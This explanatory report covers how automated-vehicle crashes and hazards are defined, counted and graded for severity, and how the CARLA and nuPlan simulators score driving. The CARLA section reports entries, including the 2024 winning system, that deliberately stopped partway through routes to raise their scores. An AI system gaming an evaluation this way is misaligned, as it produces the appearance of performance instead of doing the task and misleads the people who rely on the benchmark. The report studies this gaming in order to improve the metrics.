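# Defining and grading undesirable behaviour of autonomous vehicles

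## What a definition of a driving event has to settle

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Companies run these systems on public streets, often with no human driver in the vehicle. Regulators, researchers and the companies count collisions, near-collisions, needless braking and broken traffic rules. They first need a written rule for what qualifies, called an event definition. The count depends on this definition as well as on the driving.

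In an invented incident, a driverless car is travelling along a street with a 30 mph limit when a plastic bag drifts across its lane. The car brakes hard, and the driver behind reacts late and taps its rear bumper. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to about $600. A tow truck then collects the driverless car because one of its sensors needs recalibrating.

This could be a crash, because the two cars touched and there is a repair bill. It could also be an unnecessary slowdown, because the bag was harmless and a person would probably have driven over it. It could be both, and someone who cares only about serious collisions could reasonably call it neither. People who classify it differently are disagreeing about the rule, since nobody disputes the facts.

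### Who was driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators also use, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the human supervises continuously. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system drives in limited conditions without needing a human to take over, and at Level 5 it does so without those limits. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5. The level applies to the feature in use, so a car can be at Level 4 on a motorway and at Level 0 after the exit.

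A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still have a person helping it from elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives the ADS information or advice when it cannot proceed, but the ADS still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes from a distance and is therefore the driver. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, which closely resembles the invented incident, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead.

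When Waymo, which runs robotaxis, reports a driverless crash to the US government, it enters "none" as the driver type. Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) points out that an analyst who keeps only the reports marked "none" therefore selects Waymo's crashes, not driverless crashes in general.

### The choices inside a definition

A definition of a driving event has to settle what must physically happen and where the threshold lies. It also has to settle whether to include cases where the vehicle is hit or contributes to the event without making contact, how recently the automated driving system (ADS) must have been in control, which roads are covered, and whether to count vehicles, crashes or reports. Many definitions leave some of these points implicit.

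A driving event can be defined by contact, a manoeuvre, a breach of a traffic rule or mere closeness. The best-known rule in the United States starts from contact. It is part of the Standing General Order (SGO), under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A touch that causes no damage or injury is therefore not a crash unless someone alleges that it did, and the allegation counts even if the company has not checked it.

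Other schemes cover a wider range of events. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, has seven categories, including collision, near-collision and road-rule violation. A scheme with several categories also needs a rule for incidents that fit more than one.

A threshold is often just a number, but a small difference in driving can decide whether an event is counted. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025), which uses weekly records of human driving, defines harsh braking as a deceleration above 6 metres per second squared. A car that brakes at that rate from 30 mph stops in about 15 metres and a little over two seconds. At 5.9 it needs roughly half a metre more road than at 6.1, and the braking no longer counts as harsh.

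The SGO also sets a damage threshold, which is met when the company reasonably expects damage to exceed $1,000. The threshold does not apply if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object. The amount also doesn't matter if someone goes to hospital for treatment, an air bag deploys, a tow truck removes any of the vehicles, or any of them strikes a vulnerable road user (a person outside a car or truck, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist). A definition like this has several thresholds, and an event needs to pass only one, so on a literal reading the $600 bump is reportable because of the tow.

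The driverless car in the incident was the struck vehicle. The labels "striking" and "struck" are usually assigned without regard to fault. Jang assigns them from the geometry of the contact alone, so a car hit from behind is "struck" even if the written account blames it for stopping abruptly. This makes the labels easy to apply, but anyone who excludes struck vehicles on the theory that the other driver caused the crash will also exclude the event in which the ADS braked for a bag. NHTSA addressed this problem in a notice answering public comments, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency chose its limits on low-damage reports partly to filter out cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle. It also acknowledged that the automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it relies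 on the more severe cases remaining reportable.

Now suppose the driver behind had swerved and hit a parked car instead, without touching the driverless car. Under the SGO, the driverless car is still involved in the crash if its steering, braking, acceleration or some other aspect of its operation contributed to the other vehicle's impact, or if someone alleges that it did. A rule that requires contact with the ADS vehicle itself would exclude the event, though the braking was exactly the same. The wider rule is harder to apply, because deciding whether the car contributed takes a judgement about causes, while anyone can see contact.

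The question of who was in control comes up constantly in cars with a safety driver, a person employed to watch the system and take over if necessary, and hardly ever in cars with no human driver. If only the instant of impact mattered, a crash would not count against an ADS that gave up control one second earlier. The SGO therefore covers any crash in which the ADS was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and a failed attempt to engage the system also counts. A car at 30 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a safety driver could take over, drive well for several blocks and then make an unrelated mistake, and the crash would still count as an ADS crash. NHTSA has kept the 30-second window despite this, because handing over control takes time and people can be confused about whether they or the car are driving.

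A definition also has to settle where an event can occur. The SGO applies to publicly accessible roads. SAE International's use of "on-road" includes parking areas and private campuses that the public may enter, whereas Jang removes crashes in parking lots before making any comparison. If the bag and the bump were in a supermarket car park, whether the event counted would depend on the definition used.

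The last thing to settle is whether to count crashes, vehicles or reports. The incident is one crash involving two vehicles, but it could produce more than one report, because the company that made the ADS and the company that operates the car may both have to file, and either may later send an update. NHTSA now accepts a single report unless a second company has materially different information. Earlier versions of the order required several companies to report the same crash, so counting rows in the older files will count some crashes more than once.

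### Exposure and rate

To measure how often an event happens, an evaluator divides the number of events by exposure, the amount of driving in which the event could have occurred, usually measured in miles. A fleet with 12 events in 3 million miles has a rate of 4 per million miles. A second fleet with 6 events in 1 million miles has fewer events but a higher rate, 6 per million miles.

The exposure must cover the same driving as the events. Suppose the first fleet drove 1 million of its 3 million miles with safety drivers aboard, and its twelve events come from a list that includes only driverless events. The correct exposure is then 2 million miles, and the rate is 6 events per million miles, the same as the second fleet's. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd, 2025), a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing ADS with human driving, calls for this kind of match between outcomes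 and exposure. Where the miles are driven also matters, because a million miles on quiet suburban roads offer fewer chances of a bump than a million downtown.

The choice of unit matters here too. If human drivers on an island cover a million miles in a year and have two collisions, each between two cars, the island has two crashes per million miles but four crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the island's crash rate would therefore understate the human rate by half.

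### A rule can be exact and still miss the point

Every definition of a driving event is a rule that stands in for something people care about, such as danger or bad driving. A false positive is an event that satisfies the rule but is not an example of what people care about. A false negative is an event that matters but does not satisfy the rule.

Using tows to identify serious damage would make the tow in the invented incident a false positive. A tow is a reasonable sign of serious damage to an ordinary car, because people seldom pay for a tow truck when the car still drives. But Jang explains that fleet operators also tow a vehicle when a knock has put a sensor out of calibration, or when company policy forbids it to resume the trip. Dollar thresholds can produce false positives too. Exposed sensors are expensive, so a scrape that would cost little to repair on a family car can exceed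 the threshold on a robotaxi.

False negatives are harder to notice because they leave no record. If no one had been following the driverless car, its stop would have been just as pointless, but a definition based on crashes would have missed it. A rule based on deceleration would catch it, along with every hard stop for a child running into the road. Raising the threshold would exclude some justified stops and some pointless ones. Separating the two requires knowing what the car was braking for.

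Measuring an event more precisely does not ensure that it is the event people want to make claims about. *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019), a record of a US government meeting on measuring ADS safety, uses the example of a stop sign. An evaluator can note whether the car stopped, or can measure the distance from its front bumper to the stop line. The distance is more exact, but a car could score perfectly on both measures and then pull out in front of a cyclist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "construct mismatch" for the general problem, in which a reporting system accurately records its chosen event but people use the records to make claims about something else.

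The clearest case in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) is a robotaxi that cannot handle a situation, stops in the road as a precaution and blocks a fire engine. A definition based on contact would not count this event, because the robotaxi hit nothing. Koopman and Widen propose a much broader concept of loss, which covers the blocked fire engine because it includes harm to the wider public as well as injury and damage, regardless of who was to blame. This concept is much harder to apply consistently, because people are more likely to disagree on whether a ten-minute obstruction is a loss than on whether two bumpers touched.

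NHTSA took the opposite approach. The companies that file the reports have an interest in how many there are, so the agency wanted a definition of "crash" that left them few judgement calls.

### Three purposes of counting

The purpose of the count explains some of these choices. A regulator looking for defects wants early reports, even if some turn out not to matter. A false positive takes the company about two hours of paperwork, by NHTSA's estimate, and an official has to read it, but a missed defect may injure people. Allegations are therefore enough for a report. The regulator also does not need mileage, because a car that stops for plastic bags has a fault however far the fleet has driven. NHTSA describes the SGO as an early-warning mechanism and says that it is not currently meant for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The SGO does not require reports of near-misses, since these would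 add to the reporting burden.

Comparing an ADS with human drivers requires a definition that can be applied to both, and the human data come mostly from police records. Two drivers whose minor collision causes $600 of damage may well settle it between themselves, leaving no record. Counting a similar collision against a robotaxi would make it look worse only because its collisions are better documented. The analyst therefore needs a severity threshold above which the human records are reasonably complete, as well as exposure data for both groups. This threshold will exclude some real ADS events, which is acceptable as long as it also excludes comparable human events.

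Neither rule is much use to engineers improving the software. The bump matters little to them because it depended on someone else following too closely. They want to find every moment when the system treated a bag as a solid obstacle, including the hundreds when nobody was behind the car. They can loosen or tighten the definition whenever it helps, because no outsider has to compare this month's list with last month's.

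A count made for one of these purposes can mislead when it is used for another. Lin and colleagues argue that data gathered for monitoring, compliance or debugging can be good for that job and still be unfit for ranking systems. The SGO's $1,000 threshold is an example. NHTSA introduced it in the amendment that took effect in June 2025, to concentrate on the reports most useful to its investigators. The threshold also lowers the number of reports from that month onwards, even if cars drive exactly as they did before.

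## Scales for grading severity

A threshold determines whether an event counts, but it doesn't distinguish between events that do, such as a scraped bumper and a death. Most evaluators therefore also use a stated scale to grade severity, meaning how bad an event was or could have been. The main scales come from police work, trauma medicine and safety engineering. They grade different things, so the same crash can be serious on one scale and minor on another.

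### Police and medical grades

US police officers grade each person in a crash on KABCO, a five-letter scale. Utah Highway Safety's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* gives the national definitions:

- **K, fatal injury.** The person dies within 30 days of the crash.
- **A, suspected serious injury.** The signs include a broken or distorted limb, a cut that exposes the tissue underneath or bleeds heavily, crush injuries, major burns, paralysis, and unconsciousness when the person leaves the scene.
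- **B, suspected minor injury.** The officer can see an injury at the scene, such as a bruise, a graze or a lump on the head, but none of the signs of a serious one.
- **C, possible injury.** The person complains of pain or nausea, limps, or briefly lost consciousness, but has no visible wound.
- **O, no apparent injury.**

Officers use the latest information they have when they complete the report. The grade changes afterwards only if the person dies within the 30 days.

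Doctors and crash researchers grade individual injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V* (Wang, 2022), a statistical analysis for NHTSA, lists the scale's levels as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximum, meaning untreatable). A person's overall grade, the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS) score, is the highest of their individual grades, so someone with one level 3 injury and someone with four both score MAIS 3. An unhurt person scores 0. Death is not a level on the scale. The injuries of people who die can rate 5 or 6, so Wang puts all deaths in a separate top category.

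A serious injury usually means one rated MAIS 3 or above (MAIS 3+). *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022) describes this as the internationally accepted definition for road collisions.

### Grades for collisions and for hazards

Reed wrote that report for TRL, and it divides the collision category of TRL's taxonomy into five levels:

- **Level 1** is low-force contact that nobody reports to the police, such as brushing a kerb at low speed.
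- **Level 2** is property damage that nobody reports to the police, such as a light rear-end bump.
- **Level 3** is a police-reported collision with damage only, such as one that leaves a car blocking a roundabout.
- **Level 4** is a police-reported collision with a possible or slight injury (MAIS 1 or 2).
- **Level 5** is a police-reported collision with a serious injury (MAIS 3+) or a death.

Reed adapted an American four-level scheme, adding a fifth level to separate deaths and serious injuries from minor injuries. Reed proposes judging safety performance by collisions at Level 3 and above, and treating everything milder as a warning sign.

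These levels mix physical force, injury and police involvement, which do not always go together. The bump behind the plastic bag is Level 2 if nobody calls the police and Level 3 if somebody does, so whether it counts in the main safety measure depends on that call. A case in which a cyclist is bruised and rides away without telling the police is even harder to grade, because Level 2 covers only property damage, Level 4 requires a police report, and Level 1 would group the injury with kerb strikes.

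ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, grades hazards instead of collisions. Class S0 means no injuries, S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe or life-threatening injuries that the person will probably survive, and S3 means life-threatening injuries that the person may not survive, or fatal ones. An annex gives guide values based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). A hazard belongs in S1 if it brings more than a 10% probability of an injury at AIS level 1 or above. For S2 the injury must be at level 3 or above, and for S3 at level 5 or above, with the same 10% threshold.

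Engineers assign these classes while designing the vehicle. To decide how much protection a hazard needs, they combine its class with judgements of how often the dangerous situation arises and how well someone could control it. Koopman and Widen note that the judgement about control may be a problem when the vehicle has no driver.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

KABCO, MAIS and TRL's levels grade actual harm, whereas ISO 26262 defines severity as an estimate of the harm that can occur in a hazardous event.

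If a motorcyclist had been following the driverless car when it braked for the bag, the same braking could have killed someone. Grades based on actual harm would rate the two events very differently, although the ADS did the same thing in both. The effect of luck tends to average out over millions of miles, but serious crashes are so rare that a single fleet may not drive enough for that to happen.

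Grading potential harm makes the grade depend less on luck, but it requires the analyst to decide what else could have happened. An analyst who imagines a motorcyclist behind every braking car will grade nearly every hard stop as life-threatening, while one who changes nothing about the scene will grade only the actual outcome. Two careful analysts would probably agree on whether somebody broke a leg, but they can disagree about how much of the scene to change.

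A severity scale also depends on how harm is defined. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property or the environment and injury to animals. For example, a robotaxi that kills a dog has caused a loss under UL 4600 but no harm under ISO 26262.

Harm can also occur without a collision. Reed describes a 2019 trial in Utah in which an automated shuttle made an unnecessary emergency stop and threw a passenger to the floor, bruising and cutting their face. A doctor could give those injuries an AIS grade, but TRL's five levels do not apply because the shuttle hit nothing.

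### From change of speed to probability of injury

An injury-risk function estimates the probability that an occupant in a crash suffers an injury at or above a chosen level of severity. Its usual input is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. A car that hits a solid wall at 30 mph and stops has a delta-v of 30 mph, but one that clips a wing mirror at 30 mph has a delta-v close to zero.

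Wang fitted such functions to US crashes from 2010 to 2015, using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The formula is:

p = e^(a + bD) / (1 + e^(a + bD))

Here D is delta-v in miles per hour, and a and b are coefficients estimated from the data. For MAIS 3+ injuries in all types of crash, a is −6.9540 and b is 0.1637. At a delta-v of 30 mph, a + bD is −6.9540 + 4.911, or −2.043. Raising e to that power gives 0.130, and 0.130 divided by 1.130 is 0.115, so an occupant has an 11.5% chance of a serious injury or worse.

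Separate coefficients for each level of injury give these probabilities:

| Delta-v | Any injury or death | MAIS 3+ or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 mph | 36% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 20 mph | 56% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 30 mph | 74% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| 40 mph | 87% | 40% | 7.1% |

Doubling delta-v from 20 to 40 mph makes a serious injury about sixteen times as likely, but a scale that added up speeds would only double the severity score.

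The curves describe people in fairly bad crashes, because the sample includes only crashes in which at least one vehicle was damaged badly enough to need towing. This is why the top row implies, implausibly, that one occupant in five is hurt when the vehicle's speed does not change. Robotaxi reports include many gentler contacts. Under ISO 26262's guide values, the all-crash curves would put the S2 boundary at about 29 mph and the S3 boundary at about 41 mph, and would leave nothing in S0.

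The sample has other gaps because the investigators recorded injuries only for people in vehicles up to ten years old, and many cases had no delta-v. Wang's analysis therefore uses about 35% of the occupants in the database, after weighting, and the missing cases are not a random selection.

Wang's injury curves are also unreliable at high speeds, especially for rear-end crashes, few of which are severe. At 60 mph, the rear-end formulas give a 94% chance of a moderate or worse injury but only a 90% chance of any injury, which is impossible. Wang advises against using the rear-end curves above 40 mph. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) notes the same inconsistency and uses the any-injury curve only up to 85 km/h, about 53 mph.

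The choice of function affects the estimated risk of death even at speeds where the data are good. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, quotes an older rule from Joksch in which the probability of a death is (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. At 20 mph the rule gives 0.6%, twice Wang's figure, and at 40 mph it gives 10%, against Wang's 7%. Part of the gap may arise because Joksch's rule covers a death anywhere in a two-vehicle collision, while Wang's curve covers one occupant.

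When two vehicles collide, the lighter one has the larger change in speed, or delta-v. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which proposes a way to set and check safety targets, calculates each vehicle's delta-v by multiplying the speed at which the vehicles meet by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. If a 2,500 kg robotaxi hits a stationary 1,500 kg car at 40 mph, the robotaxi's delta-v is 15 mph and the car's is 25 mph.

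Wang's frontal curve then gives a 1.0% chance of a MAIS 3+ injury for a passenger in the robotaxi, and the rear-end curve gives a 2.8% chance for the driver of the car. The *Safety integrity framework* combines the two into the probability that at least one person suffers such an injury, which is 3.8% if the risks are independent. If the robotaxi is empty, the probability for the same driving is 2.8%, about a quarter lower.

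An evaluator who grades only the harm to people inside the ADS vehicle would favour heavy vehicles. Wieberneit and colleagues cite crash data in which the heaviest 1% of vehicles had 4.1 deaths among their own occupants per 10,000 crashes, compared with 15.8 for the lightest 1%. There were 37 deaths per 10,000 crashes in the vehicles that the heaviest 1% collided with, and 2.6 in those that the lightest 1% collided with.

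The car's delta-v, its change in velocity during a crash, is unsuitable for grading a collision with a pedestrian because the car barely slows. A robotaxi that hits an 80 kg person at 30 mph slows by only about 1 mph. Wang's injury risk curves cover only people in vehicles, so pedestrians need separate curves.

### Why the scales do not translate

Since several scales run from no injury to death, it is tempting to line them up. The invented cases below show what goes wrong.

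| Case | KABCO | MAIS | TRL level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger with a simple forearm fracture, police attend | A | 2 | 4 |
| Driver complains only of stomach pain, and doctors later find a level 3 internal injury | C | 3 | 5 |
| Passenger with critical injuries dies on day 31 | A | 5 | 5 |
| Bruised cyclist, nobody calls the police | No grade | 1 | No clear level |

The police officer rates the fracture as serious, while the doctor rates it as moderate. The officer rates the stomach pain as less severe than the doctor does. An analyst who treats the police grade A as equivalent to MAIS 3+ will therefore include some people whose injuries are below MAIS 3 and miss others whose injuries meet that threshold, and these errors may not cancel out.

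Officers sometimes have to grade an injury with very little information. In one test scenario from an NHTSA survey about crash-report forms, the driver has left for hospital before the officer arrives. Other officers confirm that the driver was injured, but nobody at the scene knows how badly. KABCO has no letter for "injured, severity unknown". C fits best on a literal reading, because it covers reported injuries that do not qualify for a higher grade, but the driver could be close to death.

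Companies reporting under the SGO choose from another set of grades: no injury, minor, moderate, serious and fatality. KABCO also has five grades, but the two sets do not match one to one. "Moderate" is an AIS term with no counterpart in KABCO, and KABCO's C is defined by the lack of a visible wound, which "minor" does not imply. A company could easily report a bruise as "minor" when a police officer would grade it B.

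The SGO grade also describes the whole crash, whereas KABCO describes each person, so a crash with one serious injury gets the same entry as a crash with four. Like the report itself, the grade can rest on an allegation. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), the field has been called "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" since 2023. A report can also miss an injury. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company may learn from the car's data that an air bag has deployed without learning whether anyone was hurt. The company must update its report if it receives new information, but it does not have to seek that information.

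Few crashes in these reports are graded as serious. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren et al., 2026) reduced 2,295 report entries, from July 2021 to June 2025, to 1,477 separate ADS crashes with usable data. Of these, 1,336 involved no injury, 109 a minor injury and only 32 anything worse. The paper had to merge moderate, serious and fatal crashes into one class, which therefore includes injuries on both sides of the MAIS 3+ boundary.

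Li and colleagues also tried to predict the class from details such as the speed limit and the vehicles' movements. Before they added their method of screening artificial training examples, the best model they compared correctly identified 38% of crashes, averaged across the three classes. Always answering "no injury" would score 33%. Such details are therefore a poor substitute for a missing injury grade.

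An empty vehicle causes a different problem, because there is nobody aboard to injure. If a robotaxi hits a wall with a delta-v of 30 mph, Wang's frontal curve gives a passenger an 11% chance of a serious injury. If the robotaxi is empty, there is no injury to grade on any injury scale. An analyst can correct for this by grading the crash as if someone had been in the car. That is fair for a claim about how well the ADS drives, but a claim about the total harm on the roads should include the benefit of the car being empty.

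When a car is empty, the obvious alternative is to grade the damage to the vehicle. The guidelines that define KABCO also define four grades of vehicle damage: none, minor, functional and disabling. Damage is disabling if it prevents anyone from driving the vehicle away. A miscalibrated sensor may stop the ADS from driving but not a person, so the scale needs a rule for which of them counts as the driver.

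### Combining grades

Once events are graded, people usually want to know which fleet did better. Suppose fleet A has 10 minor events per million miles, and fleet B has 2 minor events and 1 serious one over the same distance.

The most cautious approach is to report a separate count for each grade. Separate counts show that fleet B does better on minor events and fleet A does better on serious ones, and readers can decide which matters more. Adding the events without weights gives 10 for A and 3 for B, but this counts a serious event the same as a minor one.

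A weighted sum multiplies each count by a weight for its grade and adds the results:

| Weight of a minor event | Weight of a serious event | Fleet A | Fleet B | Better fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | B |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 22 | A |

Both rows describe the same driving, scored with different weights. The fleets tie when a serious event has a weight of 8, so anyone who knows the counts before choosing the weights can choose which fleet ranks higher. An evaluator should therefore set the weights before seeing the counts, or publish the value at which the ranking reverses.

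No set of weights is neutral. Even the order of the grades is open to dispute. Reed notes that some insurers rank deaths below serious injuries because long-term care can cost more. The weights also have to match the scale, since a weight chosen for MAIS 3+ injuries will be too high for KABCO's A, which includes simple fractures.

Injury-risk functions can provide weights based on data. Suppose each minor event had a delta-v of 10 mph, the serious one had a delta-v of 40 mph, and one person was at risk each time. Adding up the MAIS 3+ probabilities gives about 0.05 expected serious injuries per million miles for fleet A and 0.41 for fleet B. This is equivalent to giving the serious event a weight of about 80. This method replaces one value judgement with an estimate, but it ignores minor injuries and has the same weakness at low speeds as Wang's curves.

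Some people object to any weighted sum because enough minor events will always outweigh a serious one. If a serious event counts as much as 20 minor ones, a fleet with 21 scraped bumpers ranks below a fleet with one maimed pedestrian. A strict priority order prevents this by comparing fleets on the worst grade first and using the next grade only to break a tie. The fleet with the scraped bumpers then ranks higher, and would even with 1,000 of them.

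*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) presents a more flexible version, designed for choosing between a vehicle's possible manoeuvres, though the same logic can rank fleets. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a score for how badly a manoeuvre violates it. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule of higher priority. The ranking can be incomplete. If nobody has decided whether protecting a passenger comes before protecting a cyclist, two manoeuvres are not comparable when one is better for the passenger and the other is better for the cyclist, whereas a single numerical score would rank them anyway.

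A practical weakness of strict priority is that it ranks fleets first by their rarest events, which are the most subject to chance. If fleet B has driven only a million miles, its one serious event is weak evidence of its true rate. A fleet that averages one serious event per million miles will have none in about 37% of million-mile periods, assuming the events are independent. Under strict priority, having none by chance would be enough to move fleet B from last place to first.

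## Scoring rules in driving simulators

A simulator tracks the position and speed of every road user at every instant, so it can detect any contact between cars and measure how hard each one braked. A benchmark is a fixed set of test drives with a rule for scoring them, and its designers must still decide how heavily to penalise each contact and hard stop. Three widely used benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM, score the same behaviour differently, and CARLA and NAVSIM have revised their rules.

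### CARLA's driving score

CARLA is an open-source simulator with computer-generated towns. Teams submit driving software to its public competition, the Leaderboard, where the software follows set routes past staged hazards, such as roadworks or a pedestrian on the road. The score for a route is the percentage of it that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes, with a maximum of 100.

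In version 2.0, every infraction multiplied the penalty factor by a fixed number, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists by type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the rule that replaced it in March 2025:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of one type and c is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Multiplier in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty factor in 2.1 after one infraction |
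|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Suppose a car completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Version 2.1 gives it 90 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or 42.9. Version 2.0 gave 90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 37.8. (The sample results on CARLA's pages show a factor of 0.8 for a single red light, which is wrong under both versions.)

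The coefficients do not depend on how hard the car hits, although the simulator could supply the impact speed. A 2 mph nudge and a 40 mph crash into the same vehicle both receive a coefficient of 0.70. The published rules also list no exception for a collision that another driver caused.

At each quarter of the route, the Leaderboard compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and, if the car is slower, adds a penalty of up to 0.4 to the sum. Any distance the car covers off the road does not count toward its score.

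### The reward for stopping early

Under version 2.0, a car that kept going could lose more from new infractions than it gained from the extra distance. *Learning from All Vehicles* (2022) points out that a car that never moves has a perfect infraction score.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best moment to stop. Suppose infractions multiply the score by I for each kilometre driven, on average, and the route is L kilometres long. After a fraction x of the route, the expected score is approximately:

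100 · x · I^(Lx)

This score peaks when the car has driven −1/ln(I) kilometres. Their own software had an I of about 0.43, so its score peaked at 1.18 km, on routes of about 10 km. Finishing such a route gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907, which allows roughly one vehicle collision every 5 km and no other infractions.

On the official validation routes, the software completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 when allowed to keep driving. When it was made to stop after 1.5 km, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10, about five times as much, although the quality of driving was the same.

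The winner of the 2024 competition's main track, described in *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did this too. The software stopped after a set distance, but only once its wheels were nearly straight, to avoid halting in an intersection where other cars might crash into it. It scored 3.93 when it stopped after 1,300 m, 4.49 after 1,800 m, 6.87 after 2,100 m and 6.35 after 2,400 m. The difference between the last two scores is probably noise, because three later submissions at each of those distances averaged 5.87 and 5.8 respectively. The same noise affects the comparison with the runner-up, which scored 5.18. The winning 6.87 was a third higher than that, but the 5.87 average was only 13% higher.

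Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry stopped early, deliberately or not, because none completed more than about 18% of the distance. That goes a little far, since a car can also get stuck. But the CARLA team accepted the main point and announced that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. The team changed the scoring formula for that reason and advised against comparing scores between versions.

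As the table of coefficients shows, one infraction costs almost the same under both formulas. The scores separate when infractions accumulate, as in these invented runs:

| Run | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes, hits one pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes, hits five vehicles | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| Stops for good after 15%, no infractions | 15 | 15 |

Version 2.0 ranks the car that gives up above the car that hits five others, and version 2.1 reverses that order. The new order makes sense for a research competition, since developers learn little from software that never reaches the difficult scenarios, but on a real street most people would prefer the car that gives up.

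The CARLA team expected the change to make early stopping useless. This holds for a car that commits infractions at a steady rate, because each extra kilometre always raises its score under the new formula. But software that can predict an infraction can still gain by stopping early. A car with no infractions after 80% of the route has 80 points, and if it drives on, hits a pedestrian and finishes, it ends with 50.

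Longer routes still produce lower scores. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and finishes the route scores 59 over 1 km and 12.5 over 10 km, though under version 2.0 it would have scored 0.6 over 10 km. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying completion by I, the penalty per kilometre. This works like a rate with distance as the exposure, and it removes the effect of route length. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for long routes and the official score for short ones.

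A benchmark's scoring rule can also change while the score keeps the same name. *LangProp* (2024) explains that the "driving score" for Longest6, another set of CARLA routes, does not penalise running a stop sign.

### nuPlan's test for an at-fault collision

nuPlan begins with real driving. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of recordings from four cities in which people drove the car. The simulator rebuilds a recorded scene and hands the car to a planner, the part of the software that chooses its path and speed. The surrounding vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance.

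Replaying the recording causes false collisions. If the planner stops where the human drove on, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it. nuPlan therefore penalises only collisions for which the planner could be responsible. These are collisions with a stopped road user, with one in front, or with one in the next lane during a lane change. nuPlan does not penalise the planner for being hit from behind, or for any collision while its car is standing still. This test is far simpler than an inquiry into who caused a real crash. For example, it does not penalise a car that brakes for a plastic bag and is hit by the driver behind.

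A scene scores zero if the planner has an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a vulnerable road user, leaves the drivable area, travels more than 6 m in an oncoming lane, or makes too little progress. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score, as does travelling between 2 and 6 m in an oncoming lane.

The rest of the score is a weighted average of four marks. Time to collision (the time until the car would hit something if both kept their speed and direction) and progress (the distance covered compared with the human driver's) each have a weight of 5. Obeying the speed limit has a weight of 4, and comfort has a weight of 2. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), the comfort test checks forward and sideways acceleration, how quickly the car turns, how quickly that rate of turning changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The limits come from human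 driving, and a car that exceeds any of them loses the whole comfort mark.

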